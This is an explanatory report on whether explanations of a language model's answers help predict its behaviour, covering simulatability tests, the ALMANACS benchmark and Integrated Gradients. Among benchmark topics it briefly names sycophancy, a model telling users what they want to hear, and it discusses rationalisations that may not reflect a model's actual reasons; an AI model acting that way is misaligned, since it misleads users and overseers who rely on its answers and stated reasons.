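# Do explanations of a model's answers help predict its behaviour? Tests of counterfactuals, rationalisations, attention and Integrated Gradients against a no-explanation control

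## Predicting a model's answers with and without an explanation

Large neural networks learn their behaviour from data, and nobody can tell from their millions or billions of parameters why a particular input led to a particular output. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain an answer after the model has given it, for example by listing the words that mattered most or by giving reasons in ordinary language. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) treats these post-hoc explanations as an alternative to transparency, where a person can follow the workings of the model itself. A post-hoc explanation can be fluent but wrong, and there is usually no record of the true causes to compare it with. People can, however, check whether it helps them predict the model's other answers.

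Suppose a company uses a language model to screen applicants for a marketing job. Jason has a marketing degree and two years of experience, and the model answers that he is a good fit. The accompanying explanation is that his degree decided the answer. The next applicant has ten years of experience but no degree. If the explanation is right, a reader who has seen it should lean towards predicting a No, and over many applicants such readers should predict the model's answers correctly more often than readers who saw the same applications and answers without explanations.

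*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) found that four common kinds of explanation did not reliably improve predictions of a model's answers. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found the same for three tools that read a model's internal activations. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that the explanations models write of their own answers did improve predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measured effects ranging from a slight loss to a gain of 24 percentage points, depending on the form of the explanation.

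Predicting the model's answer is a way to check the explanation. Anyone with access to the model could get the answer by running it on the next applicant, as Karvonen and colleagues concede about their own test. The explanation matters most for inputs that nobody will try. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue for interpretable models partly on the ground that nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail.

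### Two tests and a control

Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed the two tasks that the present tests are based on. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person gets an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must work out how to change the input so that the model gives a different, desired output.

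*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) applied the term "simulatability" to such prediction tasks, calling a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Since then, language models and specially trained student models have also done the predicting, so this report uses "predictor" for the human or machine and "target model" for the model whose answers it tries to predict. The predictor scores a point for agreeing with the target model, so when the target model is wrong, the predictor must give the same wrong answer to score.

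Hase and Bansal changed both tasks. In their forward test, the predictor first studies a set of inputs and the target model's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicts the outputs on new inputs that come with no explanation. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, illustrate the idea with graduate admissions. A student reads past applications and the committee's decisions, then tries to predict its decisions on future ones. If the committee also gives informative reasons, the student's accuracy should rise. A remark like "We received far too many applications" would not improve it.

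In the altered-input test, the predictor sees an input, the target model's output and sometimes an explanation of that output. The predictor must then predict the model's output on a changed version of the input. In the 2017 proposal, people had to invent the change themselves. Hase and Bansal preferred to supply it instead, because collecting creative edits from people does not scale. Most papers call this test counterfactual simulation, but "altered-input test" avoids confusion with counterfactual explanations, which can appear in either test.

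Hong and Roth write the altered-input test in a form that shows what it holds fixed. Let x be the original input, y the target model's answer, e the explanation and x′ the altered input. The predictor P guesses twice:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{without}} = P(x,\, y,\, x'), \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{with}} = P(x,\, y,\, e,\, x').$$

The two guesses differ only in whether the predictor sees e. The guess without e belongs to the no-explanation control, in which the predictor gets the same inputs and outputs but no explanations. A forward test uses the same control, but the predictor studies a whole set of pairs (x, y) in the control condition and of triples (x, y, e) in the other. The simulatability gain is accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without them. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier forward test with people had included this control.

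An accuracy figure can't show whether explanations help unless it is compared with a no-explanation control. Suppose a predictor who has read the explanations correctly predicts 80 of a model's 100 hiring answers. If the model says Yes to 80 of the 100 applicants, someone who notices this and always guesses Yes also scores 80, so the explanations have added nothing. If the model says Yes to half the applicants and a predictor without explanations gets 55 right, the explanations have added 25 points. If the predictor without explanations gets 85 right, the explanations have lowered accuracy by 5 points.

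Without an explanation, a predictor can do well by guessing the more common answer, or by working out the correct answer and assuming that the target model gave it too. To prevent the second strategy, Hase and Bansal balanced their test items between cases the model had got right and cases it had got wrong. Mills and colleagues instead chose questions without an agreed correct answer, such as whether an applicant is a good fit. Some predictability remains even with such precautions. Before seeing any explanations, the undergraduates in Hase and Bansal's study correctly predicted about 63 per cent of the outputs of a model that classified film reviews and about 71 per cent for a model that classified people's incomes, where chance accuracy was 50 per cent. An accuracy of 70 per cent with explanations would therefore have been a modest improvement for the reviews but a slight decline for the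 incomes.

Some studies omit the no-explanation control. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measures "simulation precision", the share of altered inputs on which people who have seen the explanation correctly guess the model's output. It counts only inputs for which the explanation, together with the original question and answer, logically settles what the model should say. Annotators sometimes disagreed about which inputs met this condition. Some thought that an explanation comparing the lifespans of two animals settled the question "Can turtles outlive sharks?", while others thought it did not, because it mentioned neither turtles nor sharks. High precision on the remaining inputs doesn't show that the explanation helped, since people might have guessed the same outputs without it. Hase and Bansal had participants predict every item, so that an explanation covering only a few easy cases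 would gain no advantage.

Even with a control, the gain belongs to the explanation and the predictor together. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the same explanations of yes/no answers to a weaker and a stronger language model. The weaker predictor's accuracy rose by about 0.30 on average and the stronger one's by about 0.15. The stronger model already foresaw many of the answers without help, and so had less left to learn. Mayne and colleagues try to correct for this by dividing the gain by the room for improvement:

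$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where A is accuracy as a fraction. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 and a rise from 0.90 to 0.92 both come out at 0.2, meaning that the explanations removed a fifth of the errors. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction with explanations, and a negative value means that they misled. The correction has a price, which the same authors point out: when accuracy without explanations is already close to 1, the denominator is tiny and small random differences in accuracy turn into large differences in the normalised gain.

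### Four explanations of one answer

Experiments differ a good deal in what they hand to the predictor. Mills and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation, and a shortened version of one of their hiring questions is enough to show how each comes about: *Jason has a marketing degree and two years of experience. Is he a good fit for this marketing job?*

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. Mills and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the Yes-like tokens and divide by the total for the Yes-like and No-like ones. The result, f(x), is the model's probability of Yes on the input x. Say that for Jason it is 0.8. (This number and the others in Jason's case are invented.)

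**A counterfactual explanation** is the nearest input on which the model answers differently. Mills and colleagues look for it among questions that the model has already answered. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, with similar questions getting similar lists. The search then picks the most similar question whose probability of Yes differs from the original's by more than 0.2. For Jason, this might be the same question with a history degree instead of the marketing degree, and a probability of 0.3. The predictor then reads that the answer would have been 0.3 if the question had been this one. The answer does not have to cross from Yes to No, so a similar question with a probability of 0.55 would also have qualified.

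Hase and Bansal's stricter "Decision Boundary" method samples many edited versions of the input, keeps only those that change the model's prediction, and chooses the one with the fewest edits. It then shows the edits one at a time, with the model's score after each. This helps when the chosen version differs from the original in two or three places, because a reader who saw the two versions alone would have to guess which difference mattered.

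**A rationalisation** is a reason in ordinary language that the model writes for an answer it has already given. Mills and colleagues give the target model the question and its own answer, then ask it to explain its reasoning step by step. For Jason, the model might write that his degree is relevant and that two years of experience are enough for the job. The procedure doesn't ensure that this second run retraces the computation behind the first. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out its steps before it answers, so the answer can depend on them. Hong and Roth therefore test the two separately.

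**Attention weights** come from inside the model. They are one kind of feature attribution, a score for each part of the input that is meant to show its contribution to the output. Most language models are transformers, networks that process a text in layers and in each layer update every token's representation with information from other tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the architecture, gives the step as

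$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Each token has three vectors, a query, a key and a value, which the model computes from the token's current representation with learned matrices. Q, K and V stack these vectors for all the tokens. Multiplying one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how well they match. Dividing by the square root of d_k, the length of the key vectors, keeps the scores from growing with that length. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. If the final token in Jason's question has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "degree", "experience" and "Jason", and there are no other tokens, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's update is the average of the three value vectors with these weights.

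An attention-based explanation uses the output of the softmax, before it is multiplied by V. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes each row of this matrix as a probability vector over the tokens that a given token attends to. Mills and colleagues use the final layer's weights to list the 25 tokens with the most weight. The list leaves out the value vectors, which carry the content that the token picks up. Attention weights also cannot be negative, so "degree" ranks high whether the degree counted for or against Jason.

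**Integrated Gradients** is also a feature attribution method, but a more mathematical one. It starts from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. The gradient at the input itself can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, which suggests that x contributed nothing, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

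Their remedy is to follow the gradient along a straight path from a reference input b, which they call the baseline, to the actual input x:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + a(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da.$$

As a goes from 0 to 1, the point b + a(x − b) moves from the reference input to the real one. The integral averages the gradient along this path, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the change in feature i. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying this by the input's change of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

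This holds in general. For functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, as the usual networks are, the scores satisfy

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(b),$$

so they divide up the difference between the output on the input and the output on the reference input, with nothing left over. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

In Jason's case, let x₁ be 1 if the applicant has the degree and 0 if not, and let x₂ be 1 if the applicant has experience and 0 if not. Suppose the model computes the probability of Yes as f(x) = 0.1 + 0.3x₁ + 0.4x₁x₂, which is 0.8 with both and 0.1 with neither. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both variables equal a, which rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for the degree is 0.3 + 0.4a, which averages 0.5, and the gradient for experience is 0.4a, which averages 0.2. These averages are the two scores, and they add up to the 0.7 difference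 between 0.1 and 0.8. The scores are correct by the method's own standard, but a reader who used them to predict the probability for an applicant with experience and no degree would add 0.2 to 0.1 and expect 0.3, when the model gives 0.1.

In a real language model, the x's are the coordinates of the vectors that represent the tokens, and adding up the scores of a token's coordinates gives the token's score. The reference input has to be chosen, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero vector for text and a black picture for images. They recommend checking that the model's output for the reference input is close to zero, because the scores then add up to approximately the output being explained. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path approximates the integral.

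Unlike attention weights, these scores can be negative. Mills and colleagues still put them into words the same way, by listing the 25 tokens with the largest absolute scores, so their predictor gets neither the sign nor the size of any score.

Attention and Integrated Gradients often pick out different words. Pruthi and colleagues compared the top tenth of tokens that each method selected in film reviews and found that the two shared 24 per cent of them, whereas random selections would share about 10 per cent. A reader may find either list plausible, but a prediction test at least offers another way to choose between them.

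### What a prediction can establish

The test is unfair if the explanation reveals the output that the predictor has to foresee, a problem known as leakage. The original forward task is prone to leakage because the predictor reads an explanation of the test input itself. A rationalisation that opens with "Jason would do well here because", for example, already gives the answer. Leakage can also be less obvious. Pruthi and colleagues describe an attribution that highlights the first word of the input whenever the output is 0 and the second word whenever it is 1. A predictor who notices this pattern scores perfectly without learning anything about the model. The usual defence is to explain some inputs and test on others, as Hase and Bansal, Pruthi and colleagues, and Mills and colleagues do in their forward tests. In the altered-input test, the predictor still sees the explanation of the original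 input, but already knows the original output and has to predict the output for the altered input.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the answer. A rationalisation that attributes the answer to Jason's degree is unfaithful if the model responded to his first name. Mills and colleagues pair faithfulness with completeness, which is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. Completeness in Integrated Gradients is a largely unrelated property that concerns only whether the scores for one input add up.

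Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation describes the model's behaviour around one input, while a global one describes it across inputs, for instance by stating that the model never approves anyone without a degree. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that someone who wants a justification for one decision needs a local explanation, while a global one suits someone looking for bias. All four explanations of Jason's answer are local, so in a forward test the predictor has to infer the model's general behaviour from several local explanations before any of them can help with a new applicant.

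Mills and colleagues justify the test by an argument from definitions. A fully faithful and complete explanation would contain what is needed to predict the model on new inputs, so explanations that fail to support accurate prediction must be either less than fully faithful or incomplete. Mayne and colleagues start from a similar principle, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. But the argument assumes that the predictor can use what the explanation contains, and that accuracy in the no-explanation control leaves room for improvement. Nor does a failure to support prediction show that an explanation is false. "The degree counted in Jason's favour" may be true without settling what the model does with someone who has ten years of experience and no degree.

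An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without describing how the model produces them. Mills and colleagues imagine a method that answers every request for an explanation of a model's calculus answers with a short lesson in calculus. The lessons would help people predict a model that is usually right, even though the method uses no information about the model. Good prediction is therefore necessary for an explanation to be both faithful and complete, but not sufficient.

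A test that only counts correct predictions leaves out some virtues of explanations, such as brevity and robustness. A method could give every weight in the network as its explanation. A predictor with a computer could then reproduce each answer exactly, but a human reader would learn nothing from the weights. Pruthi and colleagues, who train machine students as predictors, rule this out by allowing only formats that people can read. A robust method would not give wildly different explanations for two almost identical applicants with the same answer.

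Sparsity and robustness can still matter indirectly, through their effect on the predictor. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared explanations optimised for different properties. In forward prediction, sparse explanations, which mention few features, did no better than faithful ones without time pressure, but did best with it. In the altered-input task, robust explanations did best. A language model, which is under little or no time pressure, may therefore rank the same explanations differently from a recruiter with two minutes per application.

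## A benchmark of four explanation methods with a language model as the predictor

Before 2023, researchers typically tested each explanation method on their own tasks, which made it hard to tell whether, for example, attention weights were more useful than rationalisations. Mills and colleagues built the ALMANACS benchmark to compare such methods on the same questions. It is a forward test in which GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, makes the predictions, so it needs no human participants. Mills and colleagues posted the paper in December 2023 and revised it in February 2025.

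The two target models are flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl (Flan-Alpaca), with roughly 3 billion parameters, and vicuna-7b-v1.3 (Vicuna), with roughly 7 billion. Both are open models and far weaker than the models people use today, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The design is still worth describing in detail because later tests share much of it.

### Why the questions have no correct answer

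On questions with a correct answer, GPT-4 could solve the problem itself and assume that the target model had also solved it correctly. If the target model got 90 of 100 arithmetic problems right, even a perfect explanation could improve GPT-4's predictions on only the other ten. GPT-4 can't use this strategy on a question like whether Jason is a good fit for the job, because it has no correct answer.

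In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of classifiers on tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. In one condition, the predictors got only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. They still predicted more than 70 per cent of its outputs on several datasets. The classifier had got half the test items right and half wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would have scored 50 per cent. To reach 70 per cent, the predictors must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes.

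That last figure suggests a limit to using questions without a correct answer. GPT-4 can't score well on them by knowing the right answer, but it may share some of the target model's tendencies, such as answering Yes about any applicant with a relevant degree. The no-explanation control has to account for this, since GPT-4 has the same tendencies with or without explanations.

Mills and colleagues chose twelve topics they considered relevant to safety. These include moral dilemmas, hiring decisions, sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and situational awareness (what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, such as that it is an AI system). The scenarios have unusual premises to bring out behaviour specific to the model.

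### Templates and unseen values

Each topic has 15 templates, which makes 180 in all. A template is a short scenario that ends in a yes/no question and has five slots, with 15 possible values for each slot. An invented template in the style of the hiring questions could read:

> [Name] has a degree in [subject] and [length of time] of experience in [industry]. At the interview, [name] [did something]. Is [name] a good fit for this marketing job?

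One way to fill in the template is "Jason has a degree in marketing and two years of experience in retail. At the interview, Jason asked about the salary first. Is Jason a good fit for this marketing job?" Another is "Priya has a degree in history and ten years of experience in publishing. At the interview, Priya arrived late. Is Priya a good fit for this marketing job?"

Each template has five slots with 15 possible values each, which allows 15⁵, or 759,375, versions, and the benchmark uses a small sample of them. An example is a question together with the target model's probability of Yes. Across both target models there are 180,000 training examples and 18,000 test examples. If they are spread evenly, each template has 500 training and 50 test examples per model.

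No value in a test question, such as "history", "ten years" or "arrived late", appears in any training question. Otherwise, GPT-4 could often copy the probability from a training question that differed from the test question in one slot. Instead, it has to work out how the model will treat an applicant with a history degree from examples of applicants with degrees in marketing or engineering. Mills and colleagues intended this shift to favour faithful explanations, because an explanation that captures the model's actual reasons should carry over to new values better than one that only fits the old ones.

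They also selected templates on which such generalisation is hard. This makes sense for a benchmark, because if Vicuna gave every applicant a probability of 0.8, GPT-4 could predict this from the examples alone, and no explanation could improve its predictions. But it also means that the scores don't measure how well explanations would do on an ordinary sample of questions, where a simple pattern might hold more often.

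### One prediction, step by step

In this example, the test question is Priya's application and the target model is Vicuna. Vicuna has already answered, giving Yes a probability of, say, 0.8, and GPT-4 has to predict that probability.

The procedure first retrieves the ten training questions most similar to Priya's. These will mostly be other versions of the same template, since they share its fixed wording. GPT-4 gets each of the ten with Vicuna's probability of Yes and, except in the control condition, an explanation of Vicuna's answer. It then gets Priya's question with neither a probability nor an explanation, reasons about the case in writing, and estimates Vicuna's probability of Yes.

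Leaving the test question unexplained prevents leakage, and *ConSim* (2025), a later automated test, has the same arrangement.

GPT-4's weights stay the same throughout, and it carries nothing over from one test question to the next. Only ten of the 500 or so explained training examples for a template can influence a given prediction, so GPT-4 can use only those ten to infer a general rule about how Vicuna judges applicants.

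### What GPT-4 received from each method

Mills and colleagues had to convert each method's output into text that GPT-4 could read, so a lot of what a method computes may never reach the predictor. Their choices in converting the output affected some methods more than others.

| Method | What GPT-4 reads beside each of the ten examples | What the text omits |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | Nothing further | |
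| Counterfactual | A similar training question on which the probability of Yes differs by more than 0.2, with that probability | Which of the differences between the two questions mattered |
| Rationalisation | The target model's own reasons for its answer | Any guarantee that these reasons produced the answer |
| Attention | The 25 tokens with the most attention weight | The size of the weights |
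| Integrated Gradients | The 25 tokens with the largest absolute scores | The size of the scores, and whether each token counted for or against Yes |

The counterfactual condition can give GPT-4 more examples of the target model's behaviour, an advantage that has little to do with explaining. Each counterfactual is a real training question with the target model's real answer, so GPT-4 can receive up to twenty answered questions in this condition, against ten in the control. The number may be lower, because the counterfactual for one retrieved question can be another of the ten, or can serve two of them. If counterfactuals improve a prediction, the additional data may be the reason. A control with twenty plain examples would separate the effect of more data from any effect of explanation.

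The opposite happened to the attribution methods, especially Integrated Gradients. If an applicant's degree has a score of +0.5 and their late arrival has a score of −0.4, GPT-4 receives a list containing "degree" and "late" without the signs. It can guess from general knowledge that the degree helped and the lateness hurt, but it would have guessed the same without the list. If the model instead preferred applicants who arrive late, the second score would be +0.4 and the list would be identical. GPT-4 therefore couldn't learn about this unusual preference from the list, though it is the sort of thing an explanation should reveal.

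The probabilities of the ten examples may help GPT-4 recover the lost signs. If the late applicants all have high probabilities, it can infer that lateness counts in their favour. But the control condition also includes those probabilities. The list adds a hint about where to look, and with 25 tokens the hint is not very precise. A list that long would cover most of a question as short as the invented one about Jason. The benchmark's own questions are longer, but 25 tokens can still include many words besides the few that vary between versions of a template.

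The benchmark presents Integrated Gradients to the predictor as an unsigned list of tokens in a prompt, so a poor result is weak evidence against the numerical scores, which a different predictor could have used in full.

The rationalisations needed no such translation because they were already in ordinary language. However, their quality depended on the target models, and 2023 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were not especially good at giving reasons.

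### Three ways to score a probability

GPT-4 predicts a probability, so counting correct answers would lose information. If Vicuna's probability of Yes is 0.8, guesses of 0.55 and 0.8 both count as Yes, but the second is much better. Mills and colleagues therefore use three scores that take the probabilities into account.

Their main one is the **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes/no question on which the target model's probability of Yes is p and the predictor's guess is q, it is

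$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The divergence is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart, so lower is better. If Vicuna's probability for Priya is 0.8 and GPT-4 predicts 0.6, the first term is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.230 and the second is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.139, which gives a divergence of 0.09. An uninformed guess of 0.5 would give 0.19.

The **total variation distance** is simpler. For a yes/no question it equals |p − q|, which is 0.2 for the guess of 0.6. The KL divergence penalises confident errors much more heavily. If the target model's probability is 0.5, changing the guess from 0.25 to 0.01 roughly doubles the total variation distance, from 0.25 to 0.49, but increases the KL divergence about elevenfold, from 0.14 to 1.61. A few wrong guesses close to 0 or 1 can therefore make a method's average KL divergence much worse.

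**Rank correlation** ignores the size of the probabilities and asks whether the predictor puts the questions in the right order. With n questions and no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where dᵢ is the difference between question i's place in the target model's order and its place in the predictor's. A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse. If the target model gives three applicants probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the predictor guesses 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, every guess is too low by 0.2 but ρ is 1. If the predictor swaps the first two applicants, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ falls to 0.5. This score would detect an explanation that shows which applicants the model prefers without showing how generous it is overall.

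The rank correlations for single topics are unusable. In the revised paper's table, the two target models have identical values for every topic but different means, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. The argument therefore has to rely on the KL divergence and the total variation distance.

### No method beat the control on both models

The mean KL divergences over all twelve topics are close together. Mills and colleagues also ran several naive baselines without GPT-4, including logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of input features into a probability.

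| Predictor | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 without explanations (control) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with explanations, range over the four methods | 0.09 to 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.10 |

For Flan-Alpaca, the best mean KL divergence with explanations is 0.01 lower than the control's. If the target model's probability on a question is 0.8, a guess of 0.59 has a KL divergence of 0.10 and a guess of 0.60 has one of 0.09, so the explanations would have moved GPT-4's guess by about one percentage point. Because the table gives only two decimals, the true difference between the means could be close to zero or close to 0.02. For Vicuna, no method improved on the control at this precision, and the worst method was 0.02 worse.

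Mills and colleagues call the results sobering, which seems a fair reading of the means.

The control left plenty of room for improvement, since a guess of 0.59 is far from a true probability of 0.8. GPT-4 was also only a hundredth better than logistic regression on either model. So it predicted these models rather badly, and the explanations didn't help. Mills and colleagues then used an artificial target model with known behaviour to check whether the test could detect a helpful explanation at all. They also checked whether people would perform differently from GPT-4.

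### Two topics below the average

A method can work well on one topic without this showing in its average over all twelve. The clearest candidate is the counterfactual method on sycophancy, where it lowered the mean KL divergence from 0.19 to 0.15. The control did unusually badly on this topic, so there was more room for improvement than on the others. On a question with a true probability of 0.8, the change is equivalent to GPT-4 moving its guess from 0.50 to 0.54, which is a real improvement but still far from the true value.

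Even this success calls for caution. Counterfactuals include additional answered questions, which should help most where ten examples leave GPT-4 more or less guessing. Four methods, twelve topics and two target models also give 96 comparisons with the control, so some would show a gain by chance even if no explanation carried any information. A gain of 0.04 on one topic changes the mean over twelve by only about 0.003, too little to show up in the table.

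The largest change in the other direction came from rationalisations on situational awareness. With Vicuna as the target model, the mean KL divergence rose from 0.12 without explanations to 0.27 with them. This one topic adds about 0.0125 to the mean over all twelve, which is most of the gap between rationalisation and the better-scoring control on this model.

Even on that topic, GPT-4's guesses were on average as far from Vicuna's probabilities as before, as measured by total variation distance. Most likely, the rationalisations made some guesses better and a few others extreme and wrong. Suppose, for example, that the true probability is 0.5 on two questions. Guesses of 0.25 on both have a mean distance of 0.25 and a mean KL divergence of 0.14. Guesses of 0.49 and 0.01 have the same mean distance, but their mean KL divergence is 0.81.

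Which score matters more depends on the use. Reading Vicuna's rationalisations did not hurt rough predictions of its answers. But they would have made things worse for someone who acts on GPT-4's confident predictions and has a person check only the doubtful ones, because nobody would check the extreme errors. Rationalisations could plausibly lead to such errors because they argue for one side, and a paragraph of reasons for saying Yes reads much the same whether the model's probability of Yes was 0.6 or 0.95.

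### Later tests with language models as predictors

Newer automated tests have found mostly modest gains. Poché and colleagues compared feature attributions, rationales and concept-based explanations against matching controls. Explanations slightly improved predictions for three of the four predictors, most clearly when they were concept-based. The pattern reversed for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. The largest gains came on easily confused emotion labels, such as anger and annoyance, where unaided predictions were worse. Poché and colleagues attribute the small effects mainly to predictors that classify the text themselves and make little use of the explanations.

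That diagnosis doesn't apply directly to ALMANACS, whose questions have no correct class to find. But it raises the possibility that GPT-4, too, had useful information in its prompt and made little use of it. Mayne and colleagues tested far more capable target models on altered inputs and found that the models' own explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Besides using newer models, their test gives the predictor the explanation of an input that differs from the test input in at most two features, while the ALMANACS predictor has to apply ten explanations to values that none of them mentions.

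## Does the benchmark's null result come from the explanations or from the test?

GPT-4 predicted the behaviour of Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna about equally badly with and without explanations. The explanations may have contained nothing useful, or GPT-4 may have failed to use what they contained. Poché and colleagues lean towards blaming the test for the small gains in their own experiments, because the gains stayed small across three different kinds of explanation. But they can't rule out that each kind failed for its own reasons.

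If the explanations contained no useful information, a company that wants to know how its hiring model treats late applicants should stop computing attention weights. If they did but GPT-4 interpreted them poorly, the company may only need a better way to interpret them.

Mills and colleagues ran one check with an artificial target model whose workings they knew, and another with people in place of GPT-4.

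### A target model with known weights

The artificial target is a linear model with five variables. It multiplies each variable by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and turns the total z into a probability with the sigmoid function:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is 0.5 when z is 0, and it approaches 1 when z is large and positive and 0 when z is large and negative. Mills and colleagues knew the weights, so they could write two explanations that were certainly true, one describing the model vaguely and the other stating the weights.

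| Prediction method | Mean KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the average | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 without explanations | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 with a vague but true description | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 with the weights | 0.16 |

So GPT-4 can use a true explanation in its prompt, and the scores reflect it when it does. This rules out the most damaging suspicion, that the predictor ignores everything except the questions and answers. The effect was also large, since the vague description did about a quarter better than always guessing the average. If any of the four methods had lowered the control's divergence for Flan-Alpaca by a quarter, from 0.10 to between 0.07 and 0.08, the published means would have shown it.

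But the check was easier to pass than the benchmark itself. GPT-4 without explanations did worse than a predictor that ignores the question and always gives the average, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The examples did contain the necessary information, since a short program could solve for the weights of such a model from five or six suitable ones with exact probabilities. GPT-4 had to find the pattern by reading, and apparently guessed confidently and wrongly. The explanations may therefore have helped partly by stopping GPT-4 from guessing wildly.

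A bigger difference is that both true explanations had a global part as well as a local note on each example, while the benchmark's four methods are all local. In the artificial case, the global part stated the general rule, which GPT-4 has to infer for itself in the benchmark. The check shows that GPT-4 can apply a rule it has been told, but not whether it can infer one.

Removing the global part would have tested this. Suppose each note gave every variable's contribution to the total, which is its weight times its value. (Integrated Gradients would give the same scores with zero as the reference input.) A variable with a value of 2 and a contribution of −1 has a weight of −0.5, so a careful predictor could recover all five weights from a single example in which no variable is zero. If the notes instead gave only the names of the top 25 variables, like the benchmark's attributions, every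 list would name all five. Perfect explanations would then be almost useless to GPT-4, and the null result would come entirely from the test.

GPT-4 still had a divergence of 0.16 when it knew the weights, although it then needed only correct arithmetic for a perfect score. In a sample answer that Mills and colleagues print, GPT-4 reaches a total of −1.24 and converts it into a probability of 0.775. The correct probability is about 0.22, and 0.775 corresponds to a total of +1.24. If the total was right, this one error produces a KL divergence of 0.68. A predictor that made it in one answer out of four and got the rest exactly right would average 0.17. GPT-4 may thus have lost much of the benefit of a complete explanation through bad arithmetic, making the explanation score worse.

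GPT-4's sample reasoning on the benchmark's own questions also suggests that it may have mostly compared the new question with the old ones and their probabilities, since the reasoning never mentions the explanations. This is weak evidence, because there are only a few samples and a model's written reasoning can omit things that influenced its guess.

### People on the same questions

For the human check, ten annotators worked through 1,848 prompts based on 375 questions from five of the twelve topics. Explanations did not improve their predictions overall, except that some helped with hiring decisions. GPT-4 mostly predicted the target models better than the annotators did.

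This makes it less likely that the null result is peculiar to one language model. It does less to rule out a flaw in the test, because a person who reads a list of 25 tokens without their signs lacks the same information as GPT-4.

The comparison also bears on whether GPT-4 can stand in for human readers. The benchmark would produce a false negative if it rejected a method that helps people, and a false positive if it favoured a method that helps only GPT-4. GPT-4 usually predicted better than people did, so false negatives may be rare, provided that a better predictor can learn whatever people can learn from an explanation.

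That inference confuses how accurate a predictor is with how much explanations improve its accuracy. In Hong and Roth's yes/no experiment, the stronger predictor gained less from the same explanations because it had less room to improve. So a method could help people and do nothing for GPT-4 precisely because GPT-4 is better at the task.

The hiring results may be such false negatives, since GPT-4's own clearest gain was on sycophancy. They could also be due to chance, because four methods and five topics give at least twenty comparisons, each using only a fraction of the 1,848 prompts.

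The human check provides very little evidence about false positives, which are methods that help GPT-4 but not people, because hardly any methods in the benchmark helped GPT-4. The list of five weights shows how a false positive could arise. GPT-4 gained a lot from it, but most people would need a calculator for every prediction.

### Concept-based explanations and newer predictors

*ConSim* provides separate evidence on whether explanations affect language models at all. Its target models classify texts, for example by predicting a person's profession from a short biography. The explanations are concept-based, meaning they describe patterns in the classifier's internal activations instead of scoring the input words.

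The method produces an explanation in three steps. First, an algorithm decomposes the activations in the classifier's penultimate layer into a set of directions, called concepts. Each concept then gets a description, usually the five words that activate it most strongly. For example, one concept from the profession classifier is described as "attorneys, attorney, lawyers, lawyer, counsel". Finally, the method measures the concept's importance by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output, either for a single answer (a local explanation) or for a whole class (a global one). The predictor receives the importance as one or two plus or minus signs, so unlike the predictor in ALMANACS, it gets information about the direction of each effect.

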